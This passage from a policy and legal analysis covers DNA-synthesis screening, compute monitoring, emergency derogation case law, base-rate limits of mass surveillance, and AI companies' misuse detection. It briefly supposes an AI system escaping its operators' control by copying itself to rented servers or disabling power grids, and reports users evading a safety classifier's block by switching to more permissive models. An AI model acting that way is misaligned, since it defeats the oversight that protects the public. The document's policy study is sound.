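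American rules may affect some foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could make screening the norm worldwide without a treaty. This is plausible for large suppliers that want American customers, but less so for small ones that sell only in their own countries.

DNA screening is meant to stop an individual or small group that can get a dangerous pathogen only by ordering synthetic DNA. It is weak against a researcher at a respectable institution with a good reason to order the same material, because both the sequence check and the customer check would support approval. It has almost no bearing on loss of control over AI.

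### Computing power

Large AI systems need so much computing power that only a few organisations can train them, and governments can count chips more easily than they can inspect software. Compute monitoring therefore covers developers, data centres and chip owners. The data collected are mostly quantities, locations and customers' names, which usually reveal nothing about what ordinary users write.

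The United States tried the simplest form of monitoring, mandatory reporting, in 2024. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies had to report on their training runs, who held the resulting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected both, and how the model performed in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make it misbehave). Commerce officials said by late January 2024 that the reporting had begun, but they published almost no details. The order was the legal basis for the reports, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*).

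The order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. An AI chip of the kind common in 2024 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate:

- 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for a little over three months.
- 10²³ operations would keep 100 chips busy for about a month.

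Only a handful of companies could cross the first threshold, but a well-funded university laboratory could cross the second. Compute monitoring therefore works much better for giant general-purpose systems than for specialised biological models. Finding the biological models would mean collecting reports from many more organisations, most of them doing medical research.

EU law now imposes a similar duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will do so. The AI Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

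Other measures are meant to help governments find chips or customers they do not already know about. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not cover Americans, so it would miss a domestic group renting the same machines.

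Chip location checks would help enforce export controls. A server in a known place sends a coded challenge to a chip, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down its position, and the system would flag a chip that answers from the wrong region or stops answering. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing or for whom.

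Inspecting chips would be the most far-reaching form of monitoring. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a way for states to verify an agreement that limits large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory, and developers would keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and check that the records account for the snapshots. States would also have to track the supply of chips so that inspectors know which ones exist.

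| Measure | Who would learn what | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of large training runs | The European Commission learns that a model has passed or will pass the threshold | Law |
| US reports on training runs | The Commerce Department learned about training, security and test results | Began in 2024; the president rescinded the underlying order in January 2025 |
| US export licences for advanced chips | The Commerce Department learns where chips are going and who will use them | Law |
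| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies learn who their foreign customers are and report some training runs | Rule proposed in 2024 |
| Chip location checks | The exporter learns roughly where a chip is and reports diversion to the Commerce Department | US bill introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act |
| International inspection | Inspectors learn whether training records match what the chips did | Proposal only |

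Of the three kinds of input monitoring, compute monitoring can do the most to prevent loss of control, because a government can use it to learn who is about to build an unusually powerful system. But knowing that a training run exists does not establish whether the resulting model is safe, and a company can report everything honestly and still lose control of its model. Compute monitoring also misses people who use a finished open-weight model, since running one takes far fewer chips than training it, and any threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing.

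### Powers the US government already has

Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the US government would need new legislation to create a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the training and release of advanced models. They found several existing laws that could support parts of such a system, and estimated in July 2024 how likely the government was to use each one.

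| Existing power | What it allows | Estimated use for AI oversight, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information from industry | Already in use; more use reasonably likely |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Giving some contracts priority and allocating resources for national defence | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring licences to export some goods, software and data | Already in use; more use likely |
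| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad economic sanctions in a declared emergency | Already in use; more use possible |
| Conditions on federal funding | Making contractors, and perhaps grantees, follow certain rules | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer powers | Studying industries; acting against unfair or deceptive practices | Possible for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
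| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |

The most useful of these for monitoring is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has repeatedly widened. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, including the AI sector in 1994. The 2024 training reports appear to have relied on the same section. Its weakness is that Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

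Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether the Act could support the AI reports. One critic argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues consider that argument legally dubious. They are probably right about reports, because a company that has to describe a training run can still carry it out. The objection would be much stronger against an order forbidding the run.

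Funding conditions have already been useful for DNA screening, since NSTM-6 uses them to impose it on federal grantees without an act of Congress. They would be less effective for AI because a large company with private investors can turn down a government contract whose conditions it dislikes, whereas a university laboratory may depend on federal grants.

The president must declare a national emergency to use the sanctions law, but the emergency need not concern AI. The proposed checks on cloud customers rely on an emergency that President Obama declared over cyberattacks in April 2015 and his successors have kept renewing.

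## When a danger counts as an emergency

The human rights treaties set a higher bar for an emergency than American sanctions law does. The Covenant and the European Convention require a threat to the life of the nation, and no engineered pandemic or escaped AI system has yet posed one. Whether such a danger can count before it happens depends largely on terrorism cases, because those are the cases in which governments derogated for fear of future attacks.

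### The Irish and Greek tests

The European Court of Human Rights first defined a public emergency in *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961). G. R. Lawless admitted that he had belonged to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In 1957 he spent five months in a military detention camp without trial. Ireland had brought a 1940 detention law back into force that July, days after gunmen ambushed a police patrol in Northern Ireland and killed an officer.

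The Court described an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". It accepted that Ireland faced one, although public institutions were working more or less normally. The judges pointed to a secret army on Irish soil, the harm its raids did to relations with a neighbouring state, and a steady rise in attacks since the previous autumn. They considered the danger imminent because the ambush came just before 12 July, the traditionally tense day of the Orange processions in Northern Ireland.

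The Court then asked whether less severe measures would have been enough. It decided that the ordinary criminal courts could not cope, because the IRA's secrecy and people's fear made it hard for the police to collect evidence, and that sealing the border would have hurt the whole population. The detention law also had safeguards. Parliament could cancel the powers by a simple resolution, and any detainee could take his case to an army officer and two judges. If they favoured release, the government had to free him. Lawless won his release by promising not to take part in anything illegal under the security laws.

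In a separate opinion, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, Judge Maridakis described an emergency more broadly than the Court did, as a situation that "imperils or might imperil" normal public order. The Court's definition does not include "might", which would cover almost any serious risk.

A fuller test came from the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before they reached the Court. After a group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, the new regime derogated, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought the complaints known as *The Greek Case*. In its report of November 1969, the Commission required four features:

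- The emergency is actual or imminent.
- Its effects involve the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
- It is exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions the Convention allows for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The Commission found no such emergency in Greece. The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970) records that the member states' representatives agreed the following April that Greece had violated the Convention, which Greece had by then renounced. Later cases relaxed the second feature. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) notes that a crisis in one region can be enough, as in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey.

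The Court usually defers to a government's view that an emergency exists, because it considers that national authorities know the situation better than international judges do. It refused to defer in *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021). Armenia had declared an emergency in its capital after protests over the 2008 presidential election and had banned publication of an opposition newspaper. The protests were huge and sometimes violent, but the Court held that the government had not convincingly shown that they threatened the life of the nation. A government that wants to derogate because of AI would likewise need evidence of the danger, however alarming it sounds.

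### Foreign suspects after 11 September

When the United Kingdom derogated in 2001, al-Qaeda had not yet carried out an attack on British territory. The litigation over the UK's detention scheme, which ended in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), is therefore the closest precedent for derogating against a catastrophe that has not happened.

The British government believed that the threat came mainly, though not only, from foreign nationals living in Britain who supported al-Qaeda. It could not deport some of them because they risked torture in their own countries, and it often lacked evidence that a criminal court would accept. Existing law let it hold a foreigner only while deportation was a realistic prospect. Parliament therefore created a new detention power. It took only a fortnight to pass the 125-clause bill, which the full House of Commons debated on just three days.

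Under Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the Home Secretary could certify a foreign national as a suspected international terrorist and a risk to national security, and then detain him without charge for as long as the power lasted. A special tribunal heard appeals and reviewed each certificate every six months, but the government had to show only reasonable grounds, a standard the tribunal described as "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities". A detainee could end his detention at any time by leaving for a country that would take him, and two did, going to Morocco and France. The power lapsed unless Parliament renewed it after 15 months and every year after that. The government detained 16 people in all, some for about three years and three months.

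The House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled on the scheme on 16 December 2004. Eight of its nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, two of them with considerable hesitation. Lord Hope distinguished a current emergency from the graver emergency of an imminent attack. He thought a current emergency existed because people in the country had the will and the ability to cause mass casualties. But an attack was not yet imminent, because the Home Secretary had told Parliament in October 2001 that no immediate intelligence pointed to a specific threat. Lord Hope recognised that if an attack came without warning, nobody might be able to call it imminent beforehand.

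Lord Hoffmann disagreed with the other eight. He accepted the evidence that terrorists might strike, but did not believe they could threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". The real threat to the life of the nation, he wrote, came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". His objection is much weaker against the dangers that the AI proposals are meant to prevent. A country's institutions can survive a bombing, but they might well collapse if a pathogen killed 15% of the population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

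The government lost on its choice of measure. The majority held that detention did not rationally address the threat, for three reasons:

- British suspects stayed free, although intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan.
- Foreign suspects could move to a country as close as France and go on plotting there.
- Ministers had drafted the law so broadly that it could reach people with no link to the emergency they had declared.

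Lord Bingham also pointed to a milder alternative already in use. When the tribunal released one detainee on bail, he had to wear an electronic tag, stay at home, telephone a security company five times a day and do without a computer or mobile phone. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not stop a terrorist.

The Lords also found the scheme discriminatory, because foreign and British suspects posed the same kind of threat and the government could deport neither. They quashed the derogation order but had no power to free anyone, since a British court can only declare an act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention. Most of the remaining detainees stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders that could restrict both British and foreign suspects.

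In Strasbourg, the British government took the unusual step of challenging a ruling by its own highest court. The European Court agreed with the Lords that there was an emergency and that the detention was disproportionate because it discriminated between nationals and foreigners. It upheld the unlawful detention complaints of nine of the eleven applicants.

The applicants had argued that the emergency was neither imminent nor temporary. On imminence, the Court replied that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike before taking measures to deal with it", and that British officials could reasonably fear an atrocity without warning at any time. The Court judged the officials mainly on what they knew when they derogated, though it added that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be real. It relaxed the requirement of imminence but did not abolish it. The evidence, some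 of it secret, still concerned an identified organisation that had just killed thousands of people and had supporters in Britain.

The Court observed that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and its guide repeated this in 2023. The emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted many years. A long emergency could still count against a government when judges assessed proportionality, and Parliament's annual review of the power helped the British case. The Court's factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) calls derogation "temporary, limited and supervised", but this describes the state's measures rather than the emergency. A government must lift those measures when the emergency ends, and no European rule sets a deadline for that.

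Others would be stricter. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, thinks emergencies should be temporary, according to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that measures derogating from the Covenant must be exceptional and temporary. The United States is party to the Covenant but not to the European Convention, so an American scheme would face the stricter standard, though no international court would enforce it.

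### Applying the tests to AI dangers

The four Greek features give different results for three situations that AI proposals have in mind.

| Feature | Small yearly risk of an engineered pandemic | Specific intelligence of a plot | AI system already outside its operators' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or imminent | Doubtful, with no known attacker | Yes, if the intelligence is credible | Actual, if it is already causing serious harm |
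| Involves the whole nation | Yes, if it happened | Yes, for a contagious pathogen | Depends on what the system can reach |
| Threatens organised life | Yes, if it happened | Probably, for a severe pathogen | Depends on what the system can do |
| Ordinary measures plainly inadequate | Hard to show | Mainly if the police cannot identify the plotters | Possibly, if nobody has the power to shut it down |

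If the risk of an engineered pandemic is 0.1% a year, the invented figure used earlier for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, the chance of one occurring is about one in 800 over the 15 months for which the British detention power first ran, and about 5% over 50 years. A government that derogated on this basis would probably see no such pandemic before everyone who voted for the measure had left office.

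Even an unlikely pandemic can carry a very large expected harm. One that killed 15% of eight billion people would cause 1.2 billion deaths, so a yearly risk of 0.1% amounts to an average of 1.2 million deaths a year, far more than terrorists cause. It can seem perverse that a state may derogate in response to terrorist bombings but not to this risk.

The derogation clauses, however, are for situations in which something has gone so wrong that the normal rules no longer suffice. They do not rank dangers by expected deaths. A risk that stays the same every year is part of normal conditions, and an emergency based on it would have no end, because neither a quiet year nor a foiled plot would show that the risk had passed. The Siracusa Principles' rule against derogating over a merely potential danger supports this reading.

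The best argument for derogating anyway comes from the British case, because a pathogen release, like the attack feared there, could come without warning at any time. A government would be in a stronger position if it could point to a recent change, as Ireland did with the rise in IRA attacks. For example, tests might show that a newly released model anyone could download enabled untrained people to make a dangerous virus. The European Court might accept that as an emergency, given how much it defers to governments. But Lord Hope relied on evidence of people with both the will and the capability to attack, and the test results would establish only the capability.

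Credible intelligence of a plot fits the tests much better. The danger would be imminent in the British sense even if nobody knew the date of the attack. Yet better intelligence makes a derogation less necessary, because police who know the plotters' names can get warrants, search laboratories and make arrests under ordinary law. The case for derogation is strongest when officials know a lot about the danger but little about who is behind it. If they knew that somebody in one city was growing a lethal virus, but not who, searching every laboratory there for two weeks might be strictly required, and the measure would end when the searches did.

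If an AI system has already escaped control and is doing serious damage, the danger is imminent, but a government would still have to show that the damage is serious enough to threaten the life of the nation. A system that had only copied itself to a few rented servers would be outside its operators' control without meeting that threshold, while one that was disabling power grids might well meet it. The most useful responses, such as cutting off a data centre's power or network connection, interfere mainly with property and communications, which states can often restrict under ordinary limitation clauses. A government may still lack domestic authority to act within hours. The AI shutdown bills would provide that authority, but they set their own triggers for its use. Reading citizens' messages would do little to stop the system, so it would not be "strictly required" even in a valid emergency.

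Pervasive monitoring is intended mainly for the standing pandemic risk, which fits the tests for an emergency worst. It is meant to find plotters whom nobody suspects, so it has to run before any intelligence exists. Once officials have evidence that would support a derogation, they can usually focus on particular suspects, suppliers or places and have less need to watch everyone.

If a state derogated anyway, universal monitoring would at least avoid the discrimination that the courts condemned in the British scheme. The equality argument is therefore a weak protection, since a government can answer it by extending the measure to more people. The rationality argument would be harder to answer. A state that scanned commercial chatbots but could not see the models that people run on their own computers would leave part of the same threat unaddressed, as the British government did when it detained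 only foreigners. That gap would not by itself make the monitoring unlawful, but the government would have to explain why watching everybody else was still worthwhile.

### How governments use the power to declare

National constitutions now allow a state of emergency on more grounds than they once did. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency: An Economic Analysis*, compares the constitutions that had emergency provisions in 1950 with those that had them in 2017. The share that named a national disaster as a ground for an emergency rose from 7% to 38%, and the share that named "general danger" rose from 17% to 26%. A president could plausibly count a standing risk from AI as a general danger. By 2017, 81% of these constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59%, and 56% required someone else to approve the declaration,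 up from 44%.

Governments do not always follow even these rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) checked whether 853 emergency declarations complied with the governments' own constitutions, and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. The other 738 declarations may still have been unjustified, because a government can follow its constitution and still declare an emergency it does not need.

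Bjørnskov and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. This may be because each additional approval is another rule that a government in a hurry can break, rather than because second chambers encourage abuse. The same behaviour may therefore be unlawful in one country and lawful in another. The correlation is a poor reason to drop the requirement from an AI emergency law, but it supports specifying what happens when a government ignores it, for instance by making the declaration lapse automatically.

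Natural disasters allow a more direct test of whether emergency powers save lives, because governments cannot cause an earthquake to obtain them. Economists have compared disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 yearly observations. They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and on whether doing so let it dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They then compared deaths, controlling for the number of people each disaster affected and for factors including income, population, region and type of government.

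More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, the opposite of what the usual case for such powers predicts. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this association. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall relationship with deaths, although easier declaration was associated with more deaths in earthquakes and floods. In serious disasters, governments with more constitutional emergency powers also committed more abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment.

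The researchers interpret the results as causal, because disasters strike at random and countries at greater risk of them do not have systematically different emergency constitutions. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because constitutions are not assigned at random, and a country that lets its executive suspend rights may differ in other ways that increase deaths, such as corruption or a weak press. The results also barely changed with whether a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, one would expect the harm to be concentrated where governments invoked them. The constitution may partly be a marker of how a country is governed in general.

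Even so, the finding is evidence against the assumption that a stronger executive always makes the population safer. It does not establish that removing emergency powers would save lives, and it applies only loosely to monitoring, since the deaths followed disasters that no surveillance could have prevented. The period also did not include an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI system outside human control.

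Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss found in *Emergency and Escape* (2011) that stable democracies, and countries whose courts could check the executive, were the most likely to derogate from human rights treaties between 1976 and 2007. They argue that a government under threat derogates to gain time from voters, judges and interest groups, and to assure them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A dictator who doesn't answer to these groups has less reason to derogate.

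Accountable governments are more likely both to file derogation notices and to respect rights regardless of derogation, so a simple comparison of states that derogate with states that do not could make derogation look better for human rights than it is. Whether a country has derogated also does not show how intrusive its surveillance is, because the governments with the most to hide have the least reason to report their surveillance.

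## What mass monitoring detects and how often it is wrong

Supporters of mass monitoring want it to find plotters whom nobody yet suspects. This requires screening large numbers of innocent people, some of whom the system will wrongly flag. How often a flag is correct depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of the monitored population that is dangerous. The detection rate is the share of dangerous people the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags.

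### Why most flags would be wrong

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

*b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The first part is the share of the population who are flagged plotters. The part in brackets adds the share who are innocent but flagged.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning a mass killing. Software that flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else would catch 90 plotters, but it would also flag about a million innocent people. If a DNA screening system with the same error rates checked 100,000 customers, 10 of whom were plotters, it would catch 9 plotters and flag about 100 innocent customers.

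| | Chatbot users | DNA customers |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Plotters among them | 100 | 10 |
| Plotters flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 11,000 | About 1 in 12 |

All these numbers are hypothetical, but the two results differ only because the base rate is a thousand times higher among the DNA customers. That higher base rate is the main statistical argument for input monitoring, and the argument holds only if plotters have to order DNA. If they can get it another way, the base rate among customers falls, and most of the remaining flags are false.

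A better detection rate would hardly help with the chatbots. Catching all 100 plotters would add only ten correct flags, and the million wrong ones would remain. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could flag only about 90 innocent people in a billion, a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 11 million. By a common rule of thumb, a test that makes no errors in *n* trials has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 3/*n*. To confirm such a low false-positive rate, the developer would therefore have to run the software on some 33 million accounts known to be innocent, without a single false flag.

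The example also assumes that the software assesses each person once. If it assessed each conversation separately, with the same 0.1% error rate, and people had 100 conversations a year, it would flag about 9.5% of innocent users every year, or 95 million people. That figure assumes errors fall at random. In practice they would probably cluster among people who write about violence or disease for good reasons, such as novelists and virologists, so the software would flag fewer people but flag the same ones repeatedly.

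### What more review can and cannot fix

No company would send a million unreviewed flags to the police. OpenAI, for example, has staff read flagged conversations before it decides what to do. Suppose each further review passes on 90% of the plotters who reach it and 1% of the innocent people.

| Stage | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
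| Software | 90 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| First review | 81 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 124 |
| Second review | 73 | About 100 | About 2 in 5 |

Two reviews shorten the list enough for police to investigate it, but they also wrongly clear 17 of the 90 plotters the software flagged. The calculation assumes that each review's errors are independent. If the software flags a story because it reads like a real plan, both reviewers may make the same mistake, and the second review would then remove far fewer false alarms than the table shows.

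Labour is not the main obstacle. If a first review takes ten minutes, a million reviews take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 people, which a large company can afford. AI can lower the cost further. It can read a user's whole history instead of one message and clear many innocent people before any human sees what they wrote.

No reviewer can extract information that a conversation does not contain. If a thousand virologists ask a question for every plotter who asks it, and they all use the same words, even a perfect reader who flagged the question would correctly identify a plotter only about one time in a thousand. To do better, the reviewer has to learn more about who is asking, such as where they work, what they have bought and what they have written elsewhere. The usual way to reduce false positives is therefore to collect more data about people, most of whom are innocent.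 Cheaper analysis also makes it affordable to monitor more people and services, which can lower the base rate and so raise the share of flags that are false.

Monitoring can be useful even if few of its flags are correct. To prevent a pandemic, 11,000 flags for each plotter might be tolerable if each flag led only to a second automated reading, but it would not be if each led to a police raid. The calculation also doesn't show how well real systems perform. The best-documented real case is American.

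### The American telephone records programme

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk without a court order. In 2006, the government placed the programme under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let it obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records. It renewed the order about every 90 days, according to the official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when former contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

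The records contained phone numbers, call times and durations, but not what people said. The NSA kept them in a database for five years. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the US executive branch, trained analysts could use the database for counter-terrorism.

NSA analysts searched the database by starting from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, rather than by scanning all the records for suspicious behaviour. They looked up that number's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and until early 2014 they could go one step further. If each number has 75 contacts that the search has not already reached, three steps from a single number reach about 420,000 numbers. In 2012, the NSA started from about 300 numbers.

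The board had access to classified briefings and documents, and published its findings in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The report, as quoted by Free Government Information, also found that the programme had not directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme.

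The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. A separate review group appointed by President Obama found that investigators could readily have obtained the useful records in time with conventional orders.

Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented because they thought the majority had judged the programme's value too narrowly. Brand argued that the test could not simply be whether the programme had already been the key to stopping an unknown attack. This is a fair point about rare disasters, because a useful programme might go decades without a success, but her reasoning would also make it almost impossible for any programme to fail the test. The majority's argument that ordinary investigation was already producing the same information was stronger than its argument from the absence of successes.

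The NSA began with suspects, so it avoided the worst of the base-rate problem, but it still found very little that the FBI did not already have. False positives were therefore not the main reason for the poor results. A proposal to scan AI conversations would likewise have to show that it would find something a warrant, a tip or a DNA supplier would not.

Congress replaced the programme in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the Act, telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a number the court had approved. In 2018, the NSA had 11 targets but still received about 434 million records.

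The replacement programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI looked into a person after the first of these reports but took no further action. The second led it to open an investigation. In 2018, the NSA deleted every record it had collected under the programme because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

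PCLOB reached a very different view of another NSA programme, run under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The NSA uses it to collect the content of calls and emails of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. It chooses each target individually, and had about 89,000 in 2013. In July 2014, the board found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme. In about 30 cases, the programme had provided the first lead to unknown plotters or plots.

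Comparing Section 702 with Section 215 is not enough to show that targeted surveillance works and bulk surveillance does not. Section 702 also gave analysts the content of people's communications as well as the numbers they called, and much of the evidence for its successes is secret. An AI company that scans its users' conversations reads content, as the NSA does under Section 702, but it reads everybody's, which is closer to Section 215.

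### Five cases in biology

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence of what such scanning finds. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no other private firm had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform.

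| Subject of the research | What the safety software did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help with study plans and data |
| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Allowed it, because the work aimed to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
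| Venom molecules, for painkillers and other drugs | Mostly allowed it | Help with a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it | Help with computer modelling and progress reports |

The users had hidden their identity or location, and some were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in the two toxin and venom cases it did so for breaking its location rules, not for making weapons. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm. In the chikungunya case, the scientists reached Claude through a service whose operator returned within days of the ban and also began sending biology questions to other, more permissive models.

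These cases are hard to fit into the earlier calculation because nobody can sort them into true and false positives. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and even the scientist may not know which. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A system that flags such people has found something worth knowing, but investigators may never be able to establish whether the flag was right.

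Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic chose these institutions because it was already concerned about them, so the share of worrying research is presumably much lower among all users.

Consistent with the argument about identical questions, the company believes a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in advanced biology, so it cannot block all the harm without blocking much of the benefit. The company wants to offer the strongest biological abilities only to people and institutions it has checked, and to keep enough data to spot misuse. That would make its flags more accurate, but legitimate researchers would lose their anonymity.

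Anthropic can count only the cases it found, so its detection rate can't be estimated from the report. The five users were professionals, several with state support, who had other ways to get help, so none resembled the lone attacker in Bostrom's argument. Anthropic suggests that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. Its software is designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, but the five cases don't show how well it does that.

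### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure of an AI company's monitoring began when a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that it had not seen the "credible and imminent" planning that its rules then required for a referral.

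On 10 February 2026, the user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, and then five students and an educator at the secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She was found dead in the school. Police said about 25 other people were injured, Bloomberg reported.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had already loosened its criteria some months earlier and would have referred the account under the new rules. She added that OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed a second account opened by the shooter, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the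 software's thresholds.

The software flagged the account the first time, and people decided not to call the police. The warning was less obvious to the reviewers in June 2025 than it is after the shooting, because they did not know which flagged users would kill someone. They were reading violent fantasies, fiction and anger from many users, almost none of whom would go on to attack anyone. OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it banned that month, so nobody outside the company can tell how unusual this one looked.

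It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports that the government of British Columbia says "one telephone call" to the national police could have done so. The police would have had almost eight months to act, but what they could lawfully have done would have depended on what the conversations contained and what else they knew about the shooter. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province complained that the company would not give it the conversations.

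### Should companies have to tell the police?

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026 over a school shooting. Victims' families had already filed suits there, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). The province's case rests on a duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). If the province wins, companies could face a form of reporting duty that no legislature has enacted.

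The argument for a duty to report is strongest when only the company has seen a warning. Police can combine its report with information the company lacks, such as gun ownership or earlier complaints, and so recognise a threat that would look like fantasy from the chat alone. A common rule would also stop each company from setting its own threshold for a decision that other people's lives may depend on. The premier of British Columbia called for national rules soon after the shooting.

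The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better, but opposes a lower threshold. He expects that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and lead police to investigate innocent people. He also doubts that a reporting duty could stay limited to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and documents stored online. He would first make companies publish their criteria for reporting and the number of reports they make. Governments could then write common standards if the criteria proved too strict.

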